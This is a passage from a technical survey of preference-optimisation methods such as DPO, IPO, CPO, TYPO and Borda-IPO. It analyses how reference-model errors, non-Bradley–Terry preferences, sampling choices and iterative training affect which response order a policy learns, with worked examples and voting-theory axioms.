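With $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.127. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so the loss on this pair can fall by more than 80% while the worse response remains more probable. With $c=50$ and the same $\beta$, the threshold is 0.007. If the reference model has the right order, the threshold is above 0.693, so any reduction from the starting loss preserves that order.

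At the population optimum, the loss on a label for $y_w$ is $-\log a$, so the loss threshold and the condition on $a$ are equivalent. When $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the required majority is 88.08%, so 88% is slightly too small.

IPO behaves differently because its loss has a fixed target. On the same label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(s + c - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

and it reaches zero at $s = 1/(2\tau) - c$. If $c$ is larger than $1/(2\tau)$, zero loss guarantees the wrong order. With $c=20$ and $\tau=0.1$, the target gap is 5, and a policy that hits it exactly has $s=-15$, which still makes the worse response over three million times as probable as the better one. If $c$ is at most $1/(2\tau)$, a loss no greater than $(1/(2\tau)-c)^2$ guarantees the right order. Unlike DPO's threshold, this one is sufficient but not necessary, because a policy that overshoots the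 target can have a large loss and the right order.

The next table applies both methods to an isolated pair with $c=20$ and $\beta=\tau=0.1$, assuming that the labels occur in their true proportions.

| Share preferring $y_w$ | Optimal $s$ under DPO | DPO loss on a label for $y_w$ | Optimal $s$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15.9 | 0.511 | −19.0 |
| 80% | −6.1 | 0.223 | −17.0 |
| 90% | +2.0 | 0.105 | −16.0 |
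| 99% | +26.0 | 0.010 | −15.1 |

If the better response is preferred 80% of the time, DPO cuts the worse response's probability advantage from a factor of 485 million to about 460, which leaves the order wrong. At 90%, the better response becomes about seven times as probable as the worse one. IPO never corrects the pair, however strong the preference. Even in a large pool of responses, where the difference in Borda scores can approach 1, IPO cannot shift the log-probability ratio by more than $1/\tau = 10$, and reversing the order requires a shift of about 20.

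Equal values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ do not make the two penalties equally strong, though. When preferences are nearly even, IPO moves the gap about as far as DPO if $\tau = \beta/4$, or 0.025 here. On a unanimous pair, IPO's target gap is then 20, just enough for a tie. This fairer comparison narrows the difference between the methods, but at 90% preference IPO still leaves the pair in the wrong order and DPO does not. The bounded exponents that Azar and colleagues wanted limit how far a near-unanimous preference can move the policy, and therefore how large a reference error it can correct. Chen and colleagues suggest setting each pair's margin according to its reference log-ratio.

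### Whether DPO and RLHF part ways

Yang and colleagues arrive at the same condition and draw a stronger conclusion from it. DPO's derivation puts the optimal RLHF policy into the Bradley–Terry model. According to their paper, this step assumes that the optimal policy gives the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. That requires

$$c < \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the dataset, which is Chen and colleagues' condition in terms of rewards. Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space", which contains the policies with $-c < s < 0$. Such a policy favours $y_w$ more than the reference model does, so its DPO loss is below the starting value, but it still gives $y_l$ the higher probability. For $c=20$, this covers every value of $s$ between −20 and 0. Their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only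 if the condition holds for every pair.

The condition determines whether the optimal policy has the right order, but not whether DPO and RLHF agree. According to an appendix to the paper, the algebraic substitution holds whatever the sign of $s$ at the optimum, and the assumption is needed only for the two objectives to be equivalent. But the derivation of the pairwise optimum above did not use the sign either. With $a=0.8$, $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, both methods have exactly the same optimum, $s=-6.1$, which puts the pair in the wrong order.

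The paper's proof gets a different answer because its two halves use different labels. One half, meant to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, matches DPO's predicted preference to the true preference probability, which requires some labels that favor $y_l$. The other half, meant to show that they disagree when the condition fails, starts at the RLHF optimum and shifts some probability from $y_l$ to $y_w$. The DPO loss falls in this calculation, but the calculation includes only the loss on labels that favor $y_w$.

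At the optimum for $a=0.8$, the loss on a label for $y_w$ is 0.223. Increasing $\beta(s+c)$ by 1 reduces it to 0.088, as the proof implies. Averaged over both kinds of label, however, the loss rises from 0.500 to 0.565, because the RLHF optimum minimizes the average loss. This calculation does not depend on $c$, so the shift lowers the loss with one-sided labels and raises it with two-way labels, no matter how well or badly the reference model orders the pair.

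| Labels on the pair | DPO minimiser | RLHF optimum with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for $y_w$, 20% for $y_l$ | $s=-6.1$, wrong order | $s=-6.1$, wrong order |
| All for $y_w$ | $s$ grows without limit, right order | $s=-6.1$, wrong order |

So DPO and RLHF differ when labels are one-sided, whatever the reference model. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) observe in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that with a single label per pair, DPO's minimisers do not depend on the reference model at any $\beta$. When the two methods differ, DPO's minimiser has the right order, so training passes through the undesirable solution space, and may stop in it, on the way to the minimum. The comparison also assumes that RLHF has the true reward. An unrestricted reward model trained on the same one-sided labels would also learn an unbounded reward difference, and neither method would have a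 finite optimum.

Yang and colleagues add that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy approaches $s=0$ from below, which can leave the pair misordered. The weakening can be moderate. With $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight on the pair (before multiplying by $\beta$) falls from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.12 at $s=0$. With $c=50$ and the same $\beta$, it falls to 0.007, and such a pair may well stay misordered however long training runs.

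They also estimate that their condition failed on 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was only 0.20, so the average difference was 0.02. Under a Bradley–Terry model, raters would then choose the better response 50.5% of the time. With rewards this close, the measurement mostly counts the pairs that the reference model has in the wrong order. If 90% of raters preferred the better response in every pair, and the log-ratios were roughly normally distributed with the reported spread, the condition would still fail often, on about 28% of pairs.

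### Adding a margin for the right order

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose is constrained preference optimisation, or CPO. (Contrastive preference optimisation, a separate method, has the same initials.) It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the right order directly:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}[s_\pi],$$

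where $s_\pi$ is the value of $s$ for the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. The optimum of this objective involves the reciprocals of the optimal probabilities, which nobody knows in advance. The authors substitute the reference probabilities and obtain a DPO loss with a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(s+c) - m\big)\big], \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

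The margin raises the optimal $s$ by $m/\beta$, so a large enough $\gamma$ gives every pair the right order. With $\gamma=0$, CPO is DPO.

The formula is hard to take literally for whole responses. If each token in a 20-token response has probability 0.5, the reciprocal of the response's probability is about a million. With $\gamma=0.25$, the value in the main experiments, the margin for a pair containing that response would exceed 260,000, and longer responses would have far larger margins. Every pair would have a gradient weight of almost exactly 1, and neither $\gamma$ nor the reference model would noticeably affect the gradient. Yet the results vary considerably for $\gamma$ between 0.10 and 0.40, so the experiments may have used a much smaller margin than the formula implies. An appendix describes a version with a constant margin as the most practical form. The paper's bound on the error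 from substituting reference probabilities would not apply here, because it requires $\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$ times the lowest reference probability of any response in the data.

The main results are win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each response with a baseline's. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 26.6% for CPO, 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's.

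A second experiment deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO or CPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO had scored 34.0% with the same judge and an undamaged reference model, so its win rate did drop, although the paper describes it as robust to the damage. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable solution space rose and then fell, and it fell much further under CPO than under DPO. This larger fall is the most direct evidence that CPO corrects the order, since win rates do not measure the order.

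Better ordering may not explain CPO's higher win rate, however. One control was DPO with the reference log-ratio clipped, so that a pair the reference model had in the wrong order counted as a tie. By the pairwise formula, this gives every pair the right order at the optimum. The clipped version had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, ten points below CPO with the same judge. CPO's gain over this control must therefore come from something other than removing the reference model's errors.

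The control matters even more for the paper's second method, E-CPOC, which replaces the added reward with a hard constraint that $s$ must be at least $\gamma$ for every pair. The name is short for conservative explicitly constrained preference optimisation. "Conservative" refers to the correction, which assumes the smallest possible reward difference and so needs no reward model. In the limit where its smoothing disappears, the loss simplifies to

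$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s - \max(-c,\gamma))\big).$$

For a pair that the reference model already orders correctly by more than $\gamma$, E-CPOC is ordinary DPO. For any other pair, the loss ignores the reference model and compares the policy's lead with $\gamma$ instead. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, E-CPOC becomes the clipped control. The paper proposing E-CPOC does not test it, and the control's result is not encouraging. The paper calls E-CPOC provably equivalent to constrained RLHF, but "equivalent" here means only that E-CPOC's optimal $s$ is at least as large. With $a=0.8$, $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the constrained optimum is $s=\gamma$, while E-CPOC's is $\gamma+13.9$.

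Both methods enforce the order in the labels, which may not be the order most raters would choose. With single labels, 27% of the comparisons between D and E are labeled with the wrong winner, and a hard constraint would enforce these too. The paper acknowledges that stronger adherence to the data can amplify its biases, and suggests a smaller $\gamma$ when the labels are less reliable.

### Weakening or removing the reference term

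The simplest fix is to lower $\beta$. To correct the order of a pair with $c=20$ and a 60% majority, $\beta$ must be below about 0.02. But $\beta$ applies to every pair. At 0.02, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, the optimal policy makes the first $4^{50}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as probable as the second. So a $\beta$ low enough to correct the hardest pairs removes nearly all variety elsewhere.

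Another option is to multiply $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor $k$. The condition for the right order becomes $\log\frac{a}{1-a} > \beta k c$, so halving $k$ doubles the reference error that a given majority can overcome, without strengthening the preference term. Chen and colleagues use this scaling in an experiment where ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only while the model stayed near its starting point.

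Setting $k=0$ removes the reference model, and the optimal odds become $(a/(1-a))^{1/\beta}$, which always favour the majority's choice. SLiC-HF and SimPO also compare the responses without a reference term. Yang and colleagues accept that SimPO avoids the problem, but object that it has no link to an objective that balances reward against closeness to the reference model. This is a drawback only if one wants that balance.

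Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models, or iterative training that refreshes the reference model and the data. The pairwise formula shows why refreshing the reference model can help. With $a=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, one round of perfect training moves $s$ from −20 to −6.1. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, a second round on the same preferences moves $s$ to +7.7. Two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta=0.05$, so on a fixed set of responses the gain comes entirely from a weaker overall pull toward the original model. Collecting new responses between rounds may help in other ways.

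### The interpolation criterion

Lowering $\beta$ eventually gives the right order but puts almost all the probability on the best response. Hu and colleagues formalize this problem with a criterion that the policy's probabilities should match the preferences in proportion, so that $\pi(y)/(\pi(y)+\pi(y'))$ equals the chance that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, each at odds of two to one, the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

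A loss meets the *strong interpolation criterion* if its optimal policy approaches this target as the pull toward the reference model reaches its lower limit, approaches the reference model at the upper limit, and moves from one to the other in between. The *weak* criterion differs only at the lower limit, where the policy puts all its probability on the best response. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO meets the weak criterion but not the strong one, and that the same is true of DPO if no preference is unanimous. They also prove that no loss in a broad family that includes IPO and DPO can meet the strong criterion. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for A, B and C, DPO already gives A a probability of 0.998 at $\beta=0.1$.

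Their alternative, called TYPO, takes the reference model out of the pairwise comparison and puts it in a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TYPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and no reference model. The effect on a misordered pair is easiest to see if the policy has only two possible responses, in which case the optimum is

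$$\pi(y_w\mid x) = \frac{a+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{1+\lambda}.$$

DPO multiplies the reference odds by a factor, so a large enough reference error can outweigh any given majority. TYPO instead takes a weighted average of probabilities, so the reference model's influence is limited however wrong it is. With $a=0.8$ and $c=20$, the order is right whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and increasing $c$ changes this very little.

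Even the strong criterion does not guarantee the right order at every setting, because any policy that approaches a reference model with the wrong order must eventually have the wrong order too. In the two-response case, this happens at $\lambda=0.6$. The criterion adds a way to recover the right order without giving up variety.

Hu and colleagues' second complaint concerns proportions more than order. If the reference model already matches the target on some prompts, any loss in the DPO family that improves the policy on the others will move it away from the target on the prompts it already matched. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C their target probabilities. DPO with $\beta=1$ then changes them to 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The policy is now more extreme than the preferences justify, but its order is still A, B, C. By the pairwise formula, DPO always keeps the right order when the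 reference model starts with it. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) extend both complaints to any non-deterministic target policy and propose further losses, called EXPO, that also avoid the implicit reward.

### Staying close to the reference model on purpose

One could reply that the penalty is working as intended. It is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, and a policy that stays near a misordered model will sometimes be misordered. Yang and colleagues call RLHF's misordered solution the optimal trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model. Hu and colleagues, in both papers, describe the shared goal of all these methods as a balance between the reference model and human preferences. On this view, anyone who dislikes the result should choose a smaller $\beta$ or a better reference model.

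The reply is strongest when $c$ reflects something other than quality. For example, the worse response may be a stock phrase, while the better one is just one of many good wordings. The better response then doesn't need to become more probable than the stock phrase.

The reference model's order is weak evidence about which response is better. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's test dialogues, before preference training. All scored between 45% and 47%, or between about 50% and 53% after normalising for length. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses, the usual way to make a reference model, did not raise accuracy significantly. These models contain a lot of information about what fluent text looks like, which is a good reason to stay near them, but almost none about which of two fluent responses people prefer.

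A policy can also stay close to the reference model without keeping its order on any particular pair. Suppose the reference probabilities of the better and worse responses are $e^{-100}$ and $e^{-80}$. A tabular policy could correct the order by moving nearly all of the worse response's probability elsewhere, which would add roughly $10^{-35}$ to the KL divergence. The gain in expected reward would be about as tiny, so the order of such a pair barely affects the RLHF objective. A real network can't adjust one pair alone, and correcting thousands of pairs at once could move the whole policy far from the reference model.

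## Which order is recovered when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

A uniform reference model gives every response the same probability, so it cannot cause any of the errors in the previous section. With such a reference, a tabular policy, and training on the exact preference probabilities, DPO and IPO both rank the responses by reward if those probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't fit, a response that beats every alternative in a majority vote can still rank second or lower.

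Differences between people alone can make preferences violate the Bradley–Terry condition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides raters into types, each with its own rewards, and proves that even if every type follows Bradley–Terry exactly, no single Bradley–Terry model can in general describe the mixed population.

In an invented example, raters compare three responses. Responses 2 and 3 are drafts of the same answer, but response 3 contains an obvious mistake, so 99% of raters prefer response 2 to response 3. Response 1 is written in a different style. Raters care more about style than about the mistake, but they split almost evenly on which style they prefer, so 51% prefer response 1 to response 2, and 51% prefer it to response 3. Under Bradley–Terry, odds of 1.04 to 1 that response 1 beats response 2 and 99 to 1 that response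 2 beats response 3 would imply odds of 103 to 1 that response 1 beats response 3, whereas the true odds are 1.04 to 1.

### Majority order and Borda order

Chen, He and colleagues state the relevant properties in terms of the preference matrix $P$:

- A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. Response 1 is one.
- Preferences are *transitive* if the responses can form a list in which each one wins at least half of its comparisons with every response below it. This list is the majority order, here 1, 2, 3.
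- Preferences are *strongly transitive* if, in addition, $P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk})$ whenever $i$ is above $j$ and $j$ is above $k$. A response must beat a distant rival at least as often as it beats a near one.
- A method is *order-preserving* if, for all transitive preferences, its policy never gives a response a higher probability than one above it in the majority order.

Bradley–Terry preferences are always strongly transitive, because when $i$ is preferred to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, the reward difference between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the two smaller differences. The three responses in the example are transitive but not strongly transitive, since response 1 beats response 3 only 51% of the time, while response 2 beats it 99% of the time.

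With a uniform reference model, IPO's optimal policy ranks responses by their Borda scores, $b_i = \sum_k \mu_k P_{ik}$, rather than by the majority order.

DPO's optimum has no explicit formula when Bradley–Terry fails, but it sorts the responses in the same way. Let $\theta_i$ be the implicit reward of response $i$. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives the condition that Chen, He and colleagues derive, which in expanded form is

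$$\sum_k \mu_k\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_k) \;=\; \sum_k \mu_k P_{ik} \qquad \text{for every response } i.$$

The right side is the true Borda score. The left side is the Borda score that response $i$ would have if DPO's implicit rewards were correct. DPO must therefore match every response's average result, but it can get individual pairs wrong. The left side is the same increasing function of $\theta_i$ for every response, so a higher Borda score means a higher implicit reward. With a non-uniform reference model, the argument still applies to the ratio order.

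Shirali and colleagues adapt earlier work on reward models to state this result for DPO with unlimited data, assuming that the responses in the dataset come from one sampling distribution. Holliday and colleagues give a version for a fixed group of raters who each rank all the responses, and trace it to a 2009 theorem about voting. Both assumptions keep the comparisons balanced. If raters see some pairs much more often than independent sampling would produce, ordinary Borda scores no longer determine the order.

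Uniform sampling gives the following results for the three responses. The DPO column uses $\beta = 0.4$, which pulls toward the reference model about as strongly as $\tau = 0.1$ does in IPO.

| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Borda score | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.660 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
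| 3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Both methods put response 2 first by a wide margin, although a majority prefers response 1. DPO learns implicit rewards of 0.78, 1.47 and 0 for responses 1, 2 and 3. These imply that response 1 beats response 2 33% of the time and response 3 69% of the time, when the true figure is 51% in both cases. The two errors cancel in response 1's average win rate. More data would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact preference probabilities. A smaller $\beta$ would increase response 2's lead over response 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, response 2 is about a thousand times as probable as response 1.

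### Choosing which responses to compare

The Borda scores depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In the example, the difference between the scores of responses 1 and 2 is

$$b_1 - b_2 = 0.01(\mu_1+\mu_2) - 0.48\,\mu_3 = 0.01 - 0.49\,\mu_3.$$

Response 1 ranks first only if response 3 makes up less than 1/49 (about 2%) of the samples. Response 3's share of the data determines which of the other two responses the policy ranks higher, even though response 3 loses to both.

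Could a developer fix this by choosing one good sampling distribution and always using it? Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed distribution works for all transitive preferences. The example shows why. Replace 0.51 with $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ and 0.99 with $1 - \varepsilon$. Response 1 then has a lower Borda score than response 2 whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu_3}{2(1+\mu_3)}.$$

For any share of response 3, however small, a small enough $\varepsilon$ reverses the order of the top two responses. The same example shows that no fixed distribution always puts the Condorcet winner first.

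A sampling distribution fitted to the particular preferences can rank the Condorcet winner first. If almost every sample is the Condorcet winner, its Borda score is close to one half, because it is mostly compared with itself. Every other response is mostly compared with the winner and scores below one half. The result extends to preferences with no Condorcet winner, where a suitable distribution ranks every member of the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it, above all responses outside the group.

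They argue that such sampling is plausible in practice, since good models tend to produce better responses more often. But finding the right distribution requires knowing much of $P$ in advance, and they leave its estimation to future work. The resulting policy may also be nearly useless. If almost all the samples in the example are response 1, the scores are about 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO then gives response 1 a probability of only 36% and the other two 32% each. The Condorcet winner comes first, but the policy barely reflects that response 3 is bad. Sampling responses 1 and 2 equally and response 3 only 1% of the time works better, giving probabilities of 49%, 47% and 4%.

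Recovering the whole majority order is even harder. In one construction by Chen, He and colleagues, changing the sampling distribution can move the Condorcet winner to any position except last. They also prove that for some transitive preferences, no distribution that samples all the responses recovers the whole order. The following hypothetical matrix has the majority order 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
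|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Response 1 has a higher Borda score than response 2 only if responses 1 and 2 together make up more than two thirds of the samples. Response 3 has a higher score than response 4 only if responses 1 and 2 make up less than half. No sampling distribution meets both conditions, so neither IPO nor DPO can recover the order.

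Strong transitivity removes the problem. If $i$ is above $j$ in a strongly transitive order, then $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every opponent, so its Borda score is at least as high however raters sample the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues prove this for IPO, and the Borda result extends it to DPO's ratio order. Both methods can also keep the order when preferences are not strongly transitive. In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C two thirds of the time each, but A beat C only 60% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. Both methods still keep the order A, B, C unless A or C supplies more than five sevenths of the samples.

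### How sampling changes the gaps

Sampling can change how far apart the probabilities are even when it cannot change the order. Under IPO, the log-ratio gap between responses $i$ and $j$ is $\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \mu_k (P_{ik} - P_{jk})$, which is proportional to $i$'s average advantage over $j$ against the sampled opponents $k$. Chen, He and colleagues show that if this advantage tends to be larger against strong opponents, shifting the samples toward better responses widens the gap.

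In the original Bradley–Terry example, where A beats C 80% of the time, A's win rate is 0.167 higher than B's against A or B, and 0.133 higher against C. Sampling fewer C's and more A's therefore widens the gap between A and B. But B's win rate is only 0.133 higher than C's against A, and 0.167 higher against B or C, so the same shift narrows the gap between B and C. The paper proves that the gaps widen among the good responses when a few of them compete with one another and nearly everything else is much worse, a situation it describes as common.

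DPO differs from IPO here because its optimal policy is the same for every full-support sampling distribution $\mu$ if and only if preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Under that model, the correct rewards satisfy the condition on Borda scores for any $\mu$. When preferences don't fit the model, each $\mu$ leads to a different approximation. The paper also shows that, for small changes in sampling, making $\mu$ more uniform or sampling the lowest-ranked response more reduces a weighted average of DPO's gaps. It states this result for all preference matrices, but the result can't hold under Bradley–Terry, where sampling has no effect. The result also relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the implicit rewards are far apart.

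### When each round's policy supplies the next round's data

Developers often repeat preference training, using responses from the latest model. Chen, He and colleagues model this with two parameters, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, each between 0 and 1. In round $t$, a share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the rest come from a fixed distribution. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in TYPO.) The reference model for the round is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference model and $\alpha = 1$ replaces it with $\pi_t$.

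If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability $\tfrac12 + d$. A policy that produces mostly rock creates comparisons mostly against rock, which give paper the highest Borda score. Once the policy produces mostly paper, scissors has the highest score, and so on. With uniform starting distributions, the equal policy is unstable for IPO when

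$$\alpha^2 + \frac{d^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1,$$

and the policy keeps circling around it. The corresponding condition for DPO replaces $\tau$ with $\beta/4$. If the reference model stays fixed and all the samples come from the current policy, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ oscillates when $d$ exceeds 0.043, so a cycle of 55% majorities is enough. If the reference model refreshes fully each round, any cycle causes oscillation as long as some of the samples come from the current policy.

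The paper also gives a sufficient condition for IPO to converge under any preferences. For the three-way cycle with a fixed reference model and only on-policy samples, this condition guarantees convergence if $\tau$ is above about $0.87d$, while oscillation begins below about $0.58d$. The paper proves a similar but more conservative guarantee for DPO. The practical advice for both methods is to strengthen the pull toward a fixed reference model and keep some samples from a fixed source.

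When preferences are strongly transitive, the danger is a loss of variety. If the reference model refreshes fully each round, every round widens the gaps, and the top response's probability approaches 1. With $\alpha < 1$ the process stops short of this. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the IPO update gives a policy with

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{b(y)}{\tau(1-\alpha)} + \text{constant},$$

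where $b(y)$ is the Borda score at the final sampling distribution. Repeated rounds therefore act like one round with $\tau$ reduced to $\tau(1-\alpha)$. For A, B and C with a uniform reference model, uniform sampling and $\tau = 0.25$, one round gives A a probability of 0.55. Repeating the process with $\alpha = 0.9$ eventually raises it to 0.998.

Chen, He and colleagues conclude that this concentration is largely insensitive to the choice of the original reference model. That conclusion holds when $\alpha = 1$, but for smaller $\alpha$ the formula retains the original reference probabilities, so a large enough reference error can keep the wrong response on top through any number of rounds. The lower bound in their theorem omits the reference log-ratios that appear in its proof, so it holds as stated only if the reference model puts no neighbouring responses in the wrong order.

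For responses 1, 2 and 3, on-policy sampling can recover the majority order that uniform sampling gets wrong, but the result depends on $\tau$. Suppose the reference model stays uniform, the first round samples uniformly, and every later round samples only from the latest policy. The first round makes response 3 rare, which removes most of response 2's advantage. With $\tau = 0.05$, response 1 takes the lead in the second round and keeps it, and the probabilities settle near 0.54, 0.46 and 0.005. With $\tau = 0.1$, response 1 takes the lead in the third round and loses it in the fourth. By then response 3 has become more common, because it does much better against response 1 than against response 2. The final probabilities are about 0.46, 0.50 and 0.04, which wrongly puts response 2 first.

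Experiments by Chen, He and colleagues support this pattern. They used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they chose one attribute at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores to a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They then ran the IPO update on these matrices for 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic matrices, strengthening the updates and refreshing the reference model more increased the average size of the oscillations, though results varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, the same changes left the final policy with almost no variety.

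These runs apply the update formula to small matrices and do not train a language model. The cycles come from switching attributes between pairs, so their number is weak evidence of how often real raters' majorities form cycles. The experiments also cover only cyclic and strongly transitive preferences, not the cases in between, where a single round can reverse a majority.

### DPO as a voting rule

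Holliday and colleagues show that, despite the Borda result, DPO has only a limited resemblance to a Borda election. They compare how the DPO policy and a proportional form of Borda voting respond when the raters' votes change. DPO gives response $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,u_x^{1/\beta}$, where the fitted strength $u_x$ is the exponential of the implicit reward. Proportional Borda voting gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\kappa B_x}$, where $B_x$ is the total number of pairwise wins for $x$ across all raters, with ties and missing comparisons counting half, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly $B_x$ affects the probability.

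They also examine Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, again with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their analysis uses these requirements, or axioms:

- *Monotonicity.* If a rater moves a response up and changes nothing else, the response's probability should not fall.
- *Positive involvement.* If a new rater joins and ranks a response first, its probability should not fall. Negative involvement is the mirror image for a response that the new rater ranks last.
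- *Commutativity.* Training on one group's votes and then on another's, with the first result as the new reference model, should give the same policy in either order.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Positive and negative involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLHF | Only with a strong enough penalty | No | No |

DPO is commutative because each set of votes multiplies the probabilities by its own factors, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The failure of involvement is more surprising, and a small invented election shows how it happens.

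Twenty raters rank responses X, Y and Z. X beats Y by 18 votes to 2 and Z by 16 to 4, and Z beats Y by 15 to 5. The fitted Bradley–Terry strengths give X odds of 10.4 to 1 over Y. Another rater then ranks them X, Y, Z. The model already gave X high odds of beating each of the others, but it favored Z over Y, so Y's win over Z raises Y's fitted strength by more than the new votes raise X's. The odds of X over Y fall to 10.1 to 1, even though the vote between them has moved from 18–2 to 19–2 in X's favor.

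At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power, so the ratio of X's probability to Y's falls by 30%. If the reference model favours Y strongly enough that X and Y each had a probability of about one half before the new rater joined, X drops to about 41%. This requires a reference log-ratio of about 23, which is within the usual range for whole responses. With a uniform reference model, Y would have almost no probability at $\beta = 0.1$, so the change would not matter.

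Holliday and colleagues looked for such failures in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings. Each set covers four responses and has about 17 raters on average. They took the reference probabilities from three open base models. In one case, adding a rater who ranked a response first lowered its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. In another, adding a rater who ranked a response last raised its probability from 0.07 to more than 0.99. Both cases used $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gave nearly all its probability to one response. With a uniform reference model, they found only negligible violations by DPO.

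They measured how often violations of at least one percentage point occurred among cases where a single rater could change a relevant probability by that much. DPO broke the involvement axioms in about 14–20% of these cases at $\beta = 0.1$, depending on the base model, and in up to 22% at $\beta = 0.5$. The median change was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points. At most 332 of the 1,399 cases in the dataset met this condition, so the violations affected no more than about 5% of the dataset. They consider the conditional rate the relevant one, because a low overall rate is hardly reassuring if it only reflects how seldom one rater matters. When they trained real models with DPO, nearly all of the predicted violations occurred.

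The proportional Borda rule leads to a loss on pairs of responses, which they call Borda-IPO:

$$\sum_{x\ne y}\big(h_\pi(x,y) - \kappa\,(B_x - B_y)\big)^2,$$

where $h_\pi(x,y)$ is the log-ratio gap between $x$ and $y$. It requires only one pass through the data to count the wins before training. Its unique minimiser is the proportional Borda policy for any set of votes and any full-support reference model, so it satisfies all three axioms.

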